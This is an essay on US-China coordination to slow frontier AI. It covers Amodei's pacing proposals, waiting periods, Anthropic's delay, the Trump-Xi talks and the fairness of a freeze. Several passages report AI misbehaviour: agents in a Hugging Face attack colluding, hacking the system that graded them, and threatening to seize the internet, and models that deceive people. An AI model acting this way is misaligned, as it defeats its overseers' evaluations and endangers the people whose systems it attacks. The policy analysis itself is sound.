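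In the assurance game, the only obstacle to restraint is each side's fear that the other will carry on. With these payoffs, as before, slowing down is the better choice when the chance that the other side will carry on is below two-thirds. Inspections that lowered American officials' estimate of that chance from 75 to 50 per cent would therefore be enough to change their decision, without any threats. Either side can also start alone by opening its data centres to inspectors, because a rival that is sure of its restraint does best to slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same openness would only show the rival that it could safely pull ahead.

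It isn't clear which game the United States and China are in, and the answer can change. A country that discovers how hard its own models are to control will put less value on being ahead alone. So telling a rival about one's accidents can build trust, and it may also change the game from the first table to the second.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 staff at AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for their group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with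 the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody had a good use for the time. Studying the dangers of AI on the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

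Pacing as Amodei describes it doesn't mean halting training. Developers would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
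3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators come first because someone has to verify the later promises. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work alongside their staff in a similar way. Amodei expects the second step to need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies, and the subscribers' lawsuit suggests that he is right. Government support would also change companies' incentives, because the government could use the law to punish any American company that cheats, whereas no authority can punish China or the United States for cheating.

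In November Amodei outlined a law to put this into practice. Its most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent a chain of models, each building the next, before anyone understands what is happening. An agency could extend the period.

### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

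*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 23 per cent of a 6-month lead and about 12 per cent of a 12-month one. If the lead is only the 93 days that Raschka measured for open-weight models, six weeks is 45 per cent of it.

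These percentages would measure the share of the lead lost if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, but its research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is about 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the same lead, though the group thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The result makes sense if most progress comes from research, because a run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learn in the meantime.

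The delay is therefore a smaller sacrifice than it looks, and it does less to hold back dangerous AI, though that was not its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even though the next model arrives almost on schedule. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead, so a purely selfish company might choose the same restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points to a less selfish measure, Anthropic's transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

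The group estimates that waiting periods would do more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The group assumes that a developer waits after every improvement, starting in January 2027 for the longer period.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Second delay as a share of a 6 to 12 month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 8 to 15% |
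| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 29 to 83% |

The last column shows what the United States could lose if it adopted such a rule and Chinese developers kept up their speed. By almost any estimate, the U.S. lead is long enough to absorb a 14-day wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days might use up most of the lead if it is short, so people who favor the longer wait have to explain what they would do about China.

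### Three answers to a rival that carries on

Amodei wants the United States to slow down but keep its lead. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls in place. To people who say that China makes caution impossible, he replies that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this argument and supports the three bills Amodei recommends.

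However, Amodei would like an extra year or two, and by his own figures the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States slowed down alone, the lead would probably run out before the extra time did. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either by agreement, for lack of chips, or because Chinese developers have less to copy when American models improve more slowly. He can reasonably hope for some of this, but he can't promise it.

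The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, much longer than any American lead, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

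A pause would work as a signal in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where China would use the time to catch up. The United States could limit that loss by pausing for a fixed period. A three-month pause would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead or half of a 6-month one. China's response would help to show which game it was playing, though perhaps not clearly. Chinese leaders could dismiss a short pause as a small sacrifice for a country that is ahead, or they could suspect that work was continuing in secret unless inspectors could confirm that it had stopped.

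Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and regards even Anthropic's standards as woefully inadequate. If alignment needs a year of careful work, the American lead could provide a good part of that time under Amodei's plan. But if it needs ten years, his plan mostly postpones the danger, and a deal with China becomes the main task instead of the third step.

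The Trump administration is less willing to slow down than either of them. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Trump opposes global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the White House has not rejected every precaution. Amodei says its AI accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

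Bessent's argument is sound for Chinese hackers. But a lead doesn't protect against an American model that escapes control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The sucker exemption doesn't help Trump much either, because global rules would bind China too. He could reply that China would break them. That is a serious worry, but he should insist on inspectors before refusing rules altogether.

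### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have at least started talking about AI. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents.

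The U.S. and Chinese official texts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". The White House text also calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

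It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place, and there seems to be no public report that it did. On 11 November the Russian agency Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that work on a new round had begun. In an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption in the article still listed the dialogue as due that month.

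Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

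Neither government can easily check whether a human makes the final decision in the other's command bunkers. The promise may still be worth something, because this looks like an assurance game. Neither leader would want a machine to start a war, even if the other allowed it. A limit on training large models is much more likely to tempt one side to cheat, so a promise alone would not be enough.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements about the incident channel don't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the governments to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Jerry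 McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could try out arrangements first.

The Hugging Face attack would make a good test case for the new channel, because developers in many countries use the platform. A warning within hours would have let them change their passwords and check their files, but one that came a month later would have interested mainly researchers. If the channel wouldn't have required a prompt warning in July, the two governments should lower its threshold.

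### Whether a freeze is fair to those behind

To reassure Americans, Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give American developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could read the same words as a proposal to keep the current ranking in place. Xin Qiang objected to something close to this when he said that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages. China's foreign ministry also wants rules that are "fair and equitable", with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

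The objection is stronger against some limits than others. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Limit on both countries | How long China takes to reach the present American level |
|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | It never does |
| Both go half as fast | 18 months |
| Both may go as far as the present American level | 9 months |

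If both countries go half as fast, the American lead, measured in months, doubles, so the rule is less even-handed than it sounds. A shared ceiling removes the lead, because the Americans have to wait at the ceiling while China catches up. The AI Futures Project favours limits on computing power for AI research, which raise the same problem. If each country may use half of its present computing power, the country with more chips keeps its whole proportional advantage, but it gives up far more if both have the same maximum.

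A country that is behind has no right to build something that endangers everyone just because another country has already built it. A second dangerous model adds to the danger, for Chinese people as well as Americans. But the country that is ahead can't fairly keep profiting from a model it calls too dangerous for others to have. If a freeze forbids China to train models that can break into power stations, American companies with such models should have to lock them away, or use them only for work that protects everybody, such as repairing software. Otherwise the freeze would give the United States a monopoly in the name of safety.

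The United States also owes part of its lead to export controls. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits on its progress while the controls stay in place, and would get little in return except a lower risk. If the risk is as serious as Amodei believes, reducing it is worth a great deal to China, but the United States would get the same benefit and also keep its advantage.

Better terms could answer most of the objection. Both countries would accept the same ceiling on dangerous capabilities and the same inspections, and China would have an equal say in setting the ceiling. As inspectors became able to confirm what large Chinese data centres were doing, the United States would relax its chip controls in stages announced in advance. Both countries would share their methods for making models safe. The ceiling would lapse on a fixed date unless they renewed it, so that neither could use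 an old danger to justify keeping the other permanently behind.

Other countries would need a place in these arrangements too. The Chinese commentary argues that more countries should have a voice because the whole of society will bear the consequences. An engineer in Bangalore could object to a ceiling set by China and the United States for the same reason a Chinese official objects to one set by the United States alone. Countries without frontier developers could join the talks on where the ceiling lies, and their companies could build up to it on the same conditions.

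The United States would give up the chance to move further ahead, which Amodei and Bessent would both find hard to accept. It would still have more chips than China, so if inspectors caught China cheating, American developers could probably start again faster than Chinese ones. This would give China a reason not to cheat. China would have to accept this disadvantage, at least at first, in return for being allowed to catch up to the ceiling.
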